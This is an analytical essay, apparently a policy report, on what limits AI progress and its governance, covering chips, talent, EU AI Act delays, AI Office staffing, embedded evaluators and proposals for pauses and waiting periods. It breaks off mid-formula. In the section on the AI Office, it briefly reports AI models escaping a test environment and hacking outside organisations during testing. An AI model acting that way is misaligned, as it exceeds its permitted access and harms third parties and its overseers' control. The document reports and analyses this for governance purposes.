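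Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimate the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

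But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, it would have averaged 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable units of labour. In the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and distinguishes between AI systems learning to do more of the tasks and doing the ones they already know with less compute.

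Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI both to learn new tasks and to get cheaper. If AI gets cheaper but can't learn new tasks, the tasks left to people hold back overall progress. If it learns new tasks but doesn't get cheaper, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work. Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles, and acceleration requires both figures to be above 1. The baseline estimates are 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for getting cheaper, both with very wide ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is only the share of simulations that produce self-sustaining acceleration, given rough estimates from past data, and not the probability that it will happen.

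This model does not include compute for experiments. If experiments are as important as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, the model overstates how easy acceleration would be.

More compute doesn't always help current AI agents do better research. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent wrote research papers first with Nvidia A6000 chips and then with eight H100s, which are much faster. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agent's weakness was in designing experiments. This is good evidence about small projects by an early 2026 agent, but frontier developers work at a much larger scale, and agents have improved since.

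### What this means for chip controls

The dispute over σ makes a great difference to how much a government can achieve by limiting chips. Suppose a developer has only a tenth as much compute for experiments as a leading company. With the constant-elasticity formula and equal weights on researchers and compute, this is how much more research labour it needs in order to make as much research effort as the leader:

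| σ | Research labour needed, compared with the leader |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.89 | About 25 times |
| Below about 0.77 | No amount is enough |

If σ is 2.58, a well-funded developer could largely overcome the shortage of experts by hiring. At 0.89, it would struggle to find enough people, but automated researchers might make up the shortfall. Below 0.77, the developer can't match the leader without more compute or better experiments, however much labour it has. If AI does most of the research and σ is low, governments that control chips will keep their leverage after the shortage of human experts has ended.

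Even a high σ wouldn't remove that leverage entirely, because automated researchers need chips too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that once artificial researchers are as capable as human ones, more effective compute means more research labour. A country short of chips would then also be short of researchers, however many people its universities trained. On Tadepalli's central estimate, the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would need about two and a half years before it could run as many automated researchers as the leader runs today.

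Chips may also limit how useful a discovery is. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only if the developer has enough training compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. A developer with a fixed T can improve its methods until A equals T, after which new discoveries add nothing. This would make chip controls even stronger. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but some of the most important past improvements helped large models much more than small ones.

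A government that wants to stop AI progress altogether has a harder task than one that wants to stay ahead of a rival. If small experiments are enough to find better methods, freezing the supply of chips won't stop research. Scher says nobody can reliably detect every group of eight H100s in the world. Scher's proposals for an international halt therefore restrict research as well as chips, which would mean controlling what people work on.

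### Can governments use talent as a lever?

Few people can advance frontier AI. Scher gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate, but the count ranges from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer. A government could keep track of tens of thousands of people, but it couldn't treat them like chips, because people have rights and can teach others what they know.

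Scher thinks criminalising frontier research would cut effort on it to 1–10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for companies, which need investors and can't easily hide. But a state that secretly wanted to continue the research would keep its researchers at work and protect them from prosecution.

Immigration rules are a milder and much more common way to influence where researchers work. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that non-citizens earned 59 percent of AI-relevant doctorates from American universities in 2022. Sixty percent of non-citizens with AI doctorates in the United States reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12 percent of those in other countries. More than half of those who left said immigration problems had influenced their decision.

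The council also used papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to see where top researchers work. The share at American companies fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share at Chinese companies rose from 11 to 28 percent. This is partly because China built more good places to work, with six of the 25 most productive AI research institutions in 2022, up from two in 2019. These figures are now old, and conference papers give an imperfect sample of researchers, especially since many frontier companies publish less than they used to.

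China also awarded 99 percent more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States in 2022. But the council estimates that the United States produced 90 percent more top AI researchers with doctorates. A foreign student who earns an American doctorate and then can't get a visa may be among the best researchers a Chinese company could hire.

If the United States denies Nvidia an export licence to sell a chip to China, Nvidia can still sell it to an American company. Refusing a visa is different, because the United States loses the researcher and another country may gain one. Immigration policy therefore works best as a way to attract talent. It gives a government little power to make demands, because a researcher who dislikes the conditions can usually find work elsewhere.

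In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers applying from abroad. A frontier company can easily pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but a university or a small start-up may not be able to, so the fee could leave foreign talent more concentrated in the richest companies.

The supply of graduates responds slowly to demand. Between 2015 and 2022, advertisements for AI software jobs grew by 31.7 percent a year, while doctorates relevant to those jobs grew by 2.9 percent. This gap doesn't prove there was a shortage, because people can move into AI from physics, finance or ordinary software work, as the council stresses. The faster growth in pay is better evidence of a shortage. In one survey, AI professionals' salaries rose by 10 to 13 percent between 2021 and 2022.

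### When staff use their own leverage

Researchers themselves are best placed to use talent as leverage. Their clearest success came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left.

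The staff met every condition of the leverage argument: OpenAI couldn't operate without them or replace them quickly, they were acting together, and they had a good alternative, which made their threat believable. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had full formal authority to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't use that authority once nearly everyone threatened to leave. The letter wasn't the only cause, because pressure from Microsoft and other investors also helped.

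The episode is less encouraging for people who hope that staff will make AI companies more cautious. Employees used their power to restore a popular leader and protect a company in which many of them held valuable shares. Slowing that company down could cost them money, so getting 90 percent of them to agree to it would be much harder.

Staff have since organised around safety in other ways. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Employees who slow down only their own company may help its rivals, but this letter avoided that problem because its signatories came from competing companies. However, asking a government to act puts much less pressure on an employer than threatening to resign does.

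In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether such departures would slow a company down depends on who leaves. Losing a large share of the people who build its models would probably slow it down for months, but losing only its safety researchers would hardly slow it down. Departures might still help if they alarmed the public or if the people who left went to work for regulators or outside evaluators.

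The day after Bengio's appeal, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

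The public accounts don't settle who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI could dismiss three people without putting its work at risk, so a few employees have far less bargaining power than the 700 who acted together in 2023. Individual employees have more influence through what they know. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to discover secret AI projects and suggests paying them, as America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

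### How automation could weaken staff

One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to need fewer researchers as AI improved itself, and warned, "You become irrelevant." Researchers' threat to resign would lose most of its force if AI systems could do the whole job. Until then, automation could weaken or strengthen that threat.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough AI systems to do the work of another 9,000. AI can do 90 percent of the research tasks, and only people can do the rest. In Tadepalli's model, with the baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, research output falls by only about 8 percent if half the people leave, because the remaining staff can concentrate on the work that AI can't do.

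Now suppose that the company has almost unlimited AI labour but still needs people for a tenth of the tasks. If half of those people leave, output falls by nearly half, because the tasks they do now limit what the company can produce, and each person supports far more work than before. If AI later learns to do those tasks, losing the people will make almost no difference to output.

Staff could therefore be most powerful shortly before they become unnecessary. Collective action should be easier because there would be fewer people to organise. But a company could also afford to pay a small group enormous sums to stay, and would have a very strong reason to automate their work next. If Clark's forecast is right, that stage could be over by the end of 2028.

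Automation would also reduce the number of people who know what a company is doing. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. If a dozen people supervise such a system, it has only a dozen potential whistleblowers, all of whom may have a great deal to lose. Scher points out that AI systems that do research are also easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. Governments that now learn about problems from worried employees would need to inspect companies directly, for example with the resident auditors and automated code reviews that Scher proposes.

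## Does a shortage of experts limit AI regulators?

Inspecting an AI company requires people who understand its models, and governments have trouble hiring such people. The European Union is a good test of how much this matters, because it has an unusually broad AI law and postponed a large part of that law in July 2026.

### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act fall on developers of "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers or checking people at borders. Others are safety components in products such as medical devices. Their developers have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the systems suitably accurate. The law leaves the technical details to others, so these duties depend on three kinds of organisation:

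1. **Standards bodies**, called CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards. Regulators presume that a product which follows one of these European technical standards meets the matching legal requirement.
2. **Assessment bodies** check some systems before developers can sell them. Among the listed uses, this currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition.
3. **National authorities** approve the assessment bodies and enforce most of the rules.

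All three were late. The dates below come from a timeline on the Council of the European Union's website, Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, the law firm Slaughter and May, and the European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

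| Step | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | April 2025 | New deadline of August 2026; one standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission missed the date and published a draft later |
| Duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

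The timetable for the standards was tight. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the law appeared. The first deadline came only nine months after that text, and the second fell in the same month that the duties for listed uses were due to begin. Even a standard that met the second deadline would have come too late to help, because the Commission still has to review each one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives companies the legal presumption only after this review, when the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it.

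A company can comply without a standard, but it has to work out for itself what the law requires and be ready to defend its interpretation. Some manufacturers can also avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Because the standards were late, more of these manufacturers would have needed assessment bodies, which were also late.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards or other aids were ready. Companies would then have had 6 months to prepare for the listed uses and 12 months for products, but the duties would have started no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission cited missing standards and guidance, and delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. Parliament approved an amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as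 Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The amended version dropped the condition and made the two final dates the start dates. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

Some effects of the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, and a single unit sold beforehand exempts all later units of the same model. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 may therefore be able to sell it for years without meeting the high-risk rules. Systems for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

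### Should legal duties wait for standards?

In a joint opinion issued in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected to the Commission's original plan, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. They accepted that missing standards and supervisors might justify some delay. But they warned against making the most important safeguards depend on when standards appear, since high-risk systems could stay in use without those safeguards for a long time and nobody would know when the rules would start. They also suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

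Small companies have the best case for waiting, because they can't easily pay lawyers and engineers to interpret a vague law. SME United, which represents small companies, wanted this link between duties and standards, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

The authorities' objection still seems right. A company doesn't need a technical standard to keep records or tell customers what its system is for. A conditional start would also have rewarded slow work, because company employees help write the standards and their employers save money until the duties apply. Niestadt cites a Commission estimate that the new timetable could save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

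Fixed dates remove that reward and most of the uncertainty. But Parliament and the Council postponed all the main high-risk duties together, including those that companies could have met without any standard.

### Experts, procedure or lobbying?

Procedure seems to have delayed the standards more than a shortage of experts did, judging by how the standards bodies tried to catch up. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" that lets them skip the formal vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well. They also moved some of the drafting to a smaller group, according to the law firm CMS. A shortage of experts could still have contributed to the delay, because good drafters have to understand AI, safety engineering and European law.

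Attempts to get around a constraint are one of the four signs that it binds, and the standards bodies were bypassing their own voting rules and the need for consensus. Using fewer drafters would have been an odd solution if they had mainly been short of experts. But perhaps only a few members could write good technical text. Some drafters also argued that the faster process would seriously harm the standards, so the slow procedure may have been useful.

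A better comparison is with the AI Act's own rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which call for much rarer expertise than its rules for recruitment software. The general-purpose rules started in August 2025 and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, both on schedule. Companies can show that they comply with these rules by following a code of practice, which didn't have to pass through the standards bodies. If a lack of AI experts had been the main cause of the delay, the general-purpose rules should have been late as well. Enforcing them well may still take more experts than the EU has.

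Governments were probably late to appoint national AI regulators for political and administrative reasons. A government can give the role to an existing agency without hiring anyone, although the agency will need specialists later. National Law Review reports that governments were struggling to appoint enforcers. The day after enforcement began, the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that success would depend on governments properly designating these authorities and giving them enough resources.

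Lobbying better explains why lawmakers postponed the duties when the standards were late. Slaughter and May describe "intense lobbying" for a delay, and TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of pressure from technology companies and from Washington. The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, denied that the EU was backing down and said companies needed the standards first.

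The effect of the lobbying is hard to measure. The technology association CCIA Europe asked for the fixed dates in the final law, but the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place but didn't get it. Lobbying seems to have had a clearer effect on machinery, which lawmakers exempted from most of the AI Act. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes that exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor.

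Companies could also have slowed the standards from inside the committee. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, raised questions about the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. The Ombudsman then published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) in November. Outsiders can't rule this explanation out until they can see who drafted each part of the standards.

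On the public evidence, slow procedure best explains why the standards were late. Lobbying probably helped turn the late standards into a delay for everyone, and a shortage of experts may have made matters somewhat worse.

### Hiring at the EU AI Office

Scarce expertise is a much more obvious problem at the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff in July 2026.

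Some of the most important jobs at the EU's AI Office stayed empty for a long time. Applications to become its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford.

Soares reports that 34 people work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly different figure for the unit that evaluates models. Even the two teams together are far smaller than outsiders recommend. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, thinks they should have at least 200 staff between them. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

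These 72 people have a lot to do. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole, and 27 companies had signed the code of practice by September 2025. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also made the office solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Just before the office's enforcement powers began, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

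AI companies have far more people to draw on than the AI Office. About 1,100 of their employees signed July's open letter on pacing AI development, more than seven times the AI Office's entire staff.

More staff may be on the way. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes 38 extra people as part of an expansion already under way, but Soares says the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which seems to cover the same expansion, advertises about 40 posts and reserves the right to cancel them. The contracts last one year, and the Commission can extend them to six years at most. In the same month, Parliament and the Council asked the Commission to provide enough "permanent personnel with in-depth competences".

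### Is the problem people, or the rules for hiring them?

AI Office salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, in the advertisements that Transformer examined. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Applicants must also be EU citizens, have a good command of two EU languages, and take a computer-based test. The process takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

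Britain's AI Security Institute hires from much the same pool of experts as the AI Office, but under different rules. Transformer compared the two bodies in autumn 2025, and the table adds the AI Office's 2026 staff numbers.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists | 38 in the safety team | About 90 technical staff |
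| Early funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
| Pay | Rigid EU scales | Can exceed normal civil-service pay |
| Can demand access to models | Yes, since August 2026 | No, as of autumn 2025 |

The institute recruited about 90 technical staff in two years, so a government can find such people if it tries hard enough. This suggests that the AI Office's pay scales and hiring rules limit it more than the number of experts in the world does. The comparison is imperfect because London already had a large AI industry and some researchers may prefer studying models to enforcing a law. It also can't show which of the EU's rules hinders hiring most.

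Money alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Paying 38 specialists $1 million each would cost $38 million a year. That is more than two thirds of the AI Office's early funding, but less than half a percent of the largest fine it could impose on Alphabet, which Christoph puts at over €9 billion. The office doesn't keep its fines, but the salaries are small compared with what is at stake. The harder part would be persuading 27 governments to let some officials earn several times as much as their bosses.

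The shortage of experts is a fairly weak argument against changing the AI Office's pay and nationality rules, since those changes would directly supply the missing people. It is a much stronger argument against a reform that only gives the office new tasks, as the July 2026 law did.

But governments can hire experts away from each other. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025. If every regulator raised its pay, some of the money would be spent on outbidding other regulators for the same experts, although some would attract people from companies and universities.

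### When access is what's missing

The British institute had the opposite problem from the AI Office. It had plenty of technical staff, but no law required companies to give it access to their models. CAISI, its American counterpart, can test open-weight models such as DeepSeek's without permission, but it has relied on voluntary agreements with developers to test unreleased American models. Doubling CAISI's staff wouldn't help it examine a model that a company refused to share.

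Until August 2026 the EU was in a similar position. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU could enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 40 people in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. But the office could not yet require Anthropic to provide access to the model. Anthropic had voluntarily offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

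Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask for its source code and, in extreme cases, order a company to withdraw the model. A company that breaks the main rules or refuses to provide information or access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The binding constraint on the EU's oversight of frontier models therefore probably shifted in August from legal powers to staff. American export officers face a similar shift now that Washington has restricted chip rentals. In both cases lawmakers knew in advance that new powers were likely, but most of the extra staff will arrive after those powers take effect.

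The AI Office can make better use of its experts' time in the meantime. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, recommends concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. The office can also appoint outside specialists to evaluate a model, including members of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel held its first meeting only shortly before enforcement started.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

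Companies have begun to give outside experts on-site or similar access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

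OpenAI announced its own version a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. All four can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements mainly give evaluators more access. Six people who can talk to engineers and see internal records may learn more than dozens who can only test a finished model. But they don't create new experts. METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. While evaluators are busy inside Anthropic, they aren't available to a regulator.

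The comparison with bank examiners also overstates how independent these evaluators are. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them, limit what they look at or send them away. AI companies chose these evaluators and agreed the terms with them. An evaluator who hopes to keep that access has a reason to be tactful, even when free to decide what the report says. A delay could also mean that a warning appears after the model is already in use.

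Evaluators also depend on employees who speak openly to them. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Korbak and two other safety researchers may have discouraged employees from doing so, whatever the reason for it.

The evaluators' reports still have some value, because a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to give up its veto. The most convincing evidence of independence would be METR keeping its access after a report that seriously embarrassed the company.

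### Can AI replace the missing experts?

AI systems are already good at some safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

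Hiring thousands of such automated researchers might not end a regulator's staff shortage. These faults were unusually suitable for automation because they were measurable. An agent that can score its own results can try many ideas and keep the best. A regulator often has no such score when it has to decide whether a test really detects deception, or whether a company's safety plan would still work on a more capable model.

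Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, where AI models had to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

Guessing would get 46 pairs right on average, and 55 or more about 4 percent of the time. Because 60 percent was the best result among several models, it is only weak evidence that any of them could do better than chance. The gap between the models and people is too large to be explained by luck. People scored only 77 percent themselves, so some pairs may have no clearly better proposal.

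Newer models haven't closed the gap. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun of the test, in which two other recent models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, these scores don't show that models are getting worse, but they don't support the idea that models' judgement will automatically improve along with their other abilities.

Together, these studies suggest that the scarce skill is moving from doing safety research to judging it. Suppose the imaginary regulator's 20 examiners, who each complete 5 examinations a year, spend 60 percent of their time running tests and 40 percent deciding what the results mean. If AI did all the testing, each examiner could complete 12.5 examinations a year, raising the regulator's total from 100 to 250. Faster testing couldn't raise it further, because the examiners would already be spending all their time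 on judgement.

Regulators might also have more to judge. Companies can use AI to produce safety plans, test results and arguments that a model is safe, and a regulator that receives ten times as many documents may fall further behind. The regulator could use an AI system to sort through them, but the best systems come from the companies it supervises. A regulator that used Claude to assess Anthropic would need some way to check Claude's work, which again takes people with good judgement.

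This should affect whom regulators hire. The AI Office's advertisement asks for specialists who can develop benchmarks and run evaluations, and AI may soon do much of that work. Experienced researchers who can tell a good test from a bad one will probably stay valuable for longer, but companies also pay them the most. Most of them learned to judge research by doing it for years. If AI systems take over the simpler projects, fewer young researchers will get that practice, and regulators could find experienced researchers even harder to hire in ten years.

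## How should a bottleneck change the choice of institution?

A government that can't hire enough experienced researchers can still choose what to build with the ones it has. It might buy computers for universities, join an international inspectorate, or make AI companies wait before they use a new model. Whether any of these is worth the effort depends largely on what is limiting the result the government wants.

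### Judging leverage step by step

Before choosing a design, a government can work through seven steps:

1. **Name the goal.** Say whose conduct should change, and in what way.
2. **List what the goal requires.** Include legal powers, staff, information and the agreement of other governments, as well as chips.
3. **Find what binds.** Prices, queues and attempts to get around a shortage are the usual evidence.
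4. **Ask who controls it.** The institution also needs authority over whoever that is.
5. **Estimate how fast others can go round it.** Assume that they have money and a strong reason to try.
6. **Ask what binds next.** A design that works will bring some other limit into play.
7. **Count the costs.** Include the costs to people who were never the target.

Someone who begins with the fourth step will probably settle on a goal that happens to suit chips. Chips are an appealing place to start because a few companies control the supply of advanced ones and governments know where to find those companies. But control over chips would do almost nothing about unfair recruitment software, for example, which needs very little computing power.

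The third and fourth steps can also give different answers. An institution may control chips but lack access to models. It can then use its control over chips to get that access. For example, a government could license large chip purchases on condition that the buyer gives outside evaluators access to its models.

Governments already run public computing programmes, which give researchers time on state-funded chips. The other three designs considered here are proposals. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, with access to chips and markets as the reward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop the largest training runs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief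 executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require outside testing and a waiting period.

| Design | Relieves | Uses | Ignores or leaves open | How others could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Researchers' shortage of chips | Very little | What frontier companies do | Rent chips elsewhere |
| Certified countries | Small countries' shortage of inspectors | Access to chips and markets | How to bring in both the United States and China | Make chips at home, or hide where AI work was done |
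| Pause button | The lack of any means to enforce a pause | Control over chips and chip factories | How to get governments to agree | Use old or smuggled chips and better methods |
| Testing and waiting | Evaluators' shortage of time and access | Legal authority over a few companies | Who does the testing, and the exact limits | Improve models in small steps, or move abroad |

### Public computers for researchers

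Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 300 times as many. Public computing is therefore a poor way to compete with frontier companies, but that is rarely its purpose. Much safety research uses small models or ones anybody can download, and a few hundred chips are plenty for that.

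Sastry and colleagues call this use of compute "allocation". A government steers progress toward work it considers beneficial, for instance by reserving chips for safety research, without forbidding anything. This gives it little leverage. If it required users to publish their safety results, a university team that can't afford to rent chips would probably comply, but a company would get compute elsewhere. A programme meant to relieve a shortage doesn't need leverage, though, and taxpayers bear most of its costs.

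The next constraint is probably people. In CSET's 2022 survey, more researchers said they would spend extra money on staff than on compute, so a programme that also pays for engineers may achieve more than one that buys twice as many chips.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would inspect countries rather than companies. It would certify countries that had put minimum safety rules into law and could reliably enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Certified countries would license large AI models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips.

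International agreements are often weak because punishing a violator is expensive and each government would rather leave it to another. Under a proposal by Trager and colleagues, a country would have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcement only by acting together. But Trager and colleagues admit that this version would take more political will to launch, and that if one important market left, a chain of others could follow.

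The organisation would also relieve a shortage of experts by inspecting companies on behalf of small countries that asked it to. Suppose 20 countries each have two AI systems to examine a year, and one examiner can complete five. If every country hires its own examiner, they need 20 people, each busy only 40 percent of the time. A shared team of eight could do all 40 examinations.

The promise of chips is a strong incentive for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which can't make their own. It is much weaker for China, which has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, and for the United States, which can't easily be denied chips that its own companies design. Yet nearly all frontier models come from these two countries. The import rule reaches further, because Chinese companies want to sell abroad, but customs officers can't tell which AI model was used to help design a product such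 as a car. This institutional design would probably do the most good in countries that host large data centres, where it could stop developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

### A pause button for compute

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose three sets of tools to make very large training runs practically impossible. Technical tools would limit the chips, for example by making them stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence. A registry would track chips and their users. Export controls and limits on chip production would provide the legal force.

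They compare these sets to the legs of a tripod, which may collapse if one is missing. Taken literally, the comparison describes a strict bottleneck, which is too pessimistic. Existing export controls have limited China's computing power despite heavy smuggling and without any locks inside the chips. The locks would help most where the other two sets are weak.

How easily developers could get round the pause button depends on the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals often mention 10^25 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent of that speed, it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a developer needs

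10^25 / (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 2,900 chips

to reach the ceiling in that time. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 would fill more than 200 clusters of this size. Isambard-AI could cross the ceiling in less than two months.

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to enforce, because a developer would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days to reach it, and few sites are that large. But better methods would soon make any fixed ceiling too high, so Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts keep lowering it. Inspectors would then have to watch more and more small clusters, and the number of inspectors would become the next constraint.

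Locks in new chips would also leave existing chips unlocked. Nvidia alone expected to sell more computing power in 2026 than the whole world had in May of that year, so if every new chip had a lock, locked chips would soon be the majority. But the unlocked chips could still train many models above the ceiling.

A simpler kind of pause needs no new hardware. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require companies to use all their compute for running models for customers. Checking how the chips were used would be a heavy burden, but the pause could start much sooner.

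### Testing and waiting periods

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow development enough for safety work to keep up. Under the proposed law, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI*, companies would assess the risks of new models when training or internal use begins, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test them. Evaluators inside the companies would have access similar to that of employees. The government could stop a training run as well as a release, which Parekh calls close to "a license to train".

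The law would also make a company wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, with an exception for safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now and says it may lengthen that period.

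If a company normally takes T days to get from one generation of models to the next, a wait of W days allows at most

365 / (T + W)

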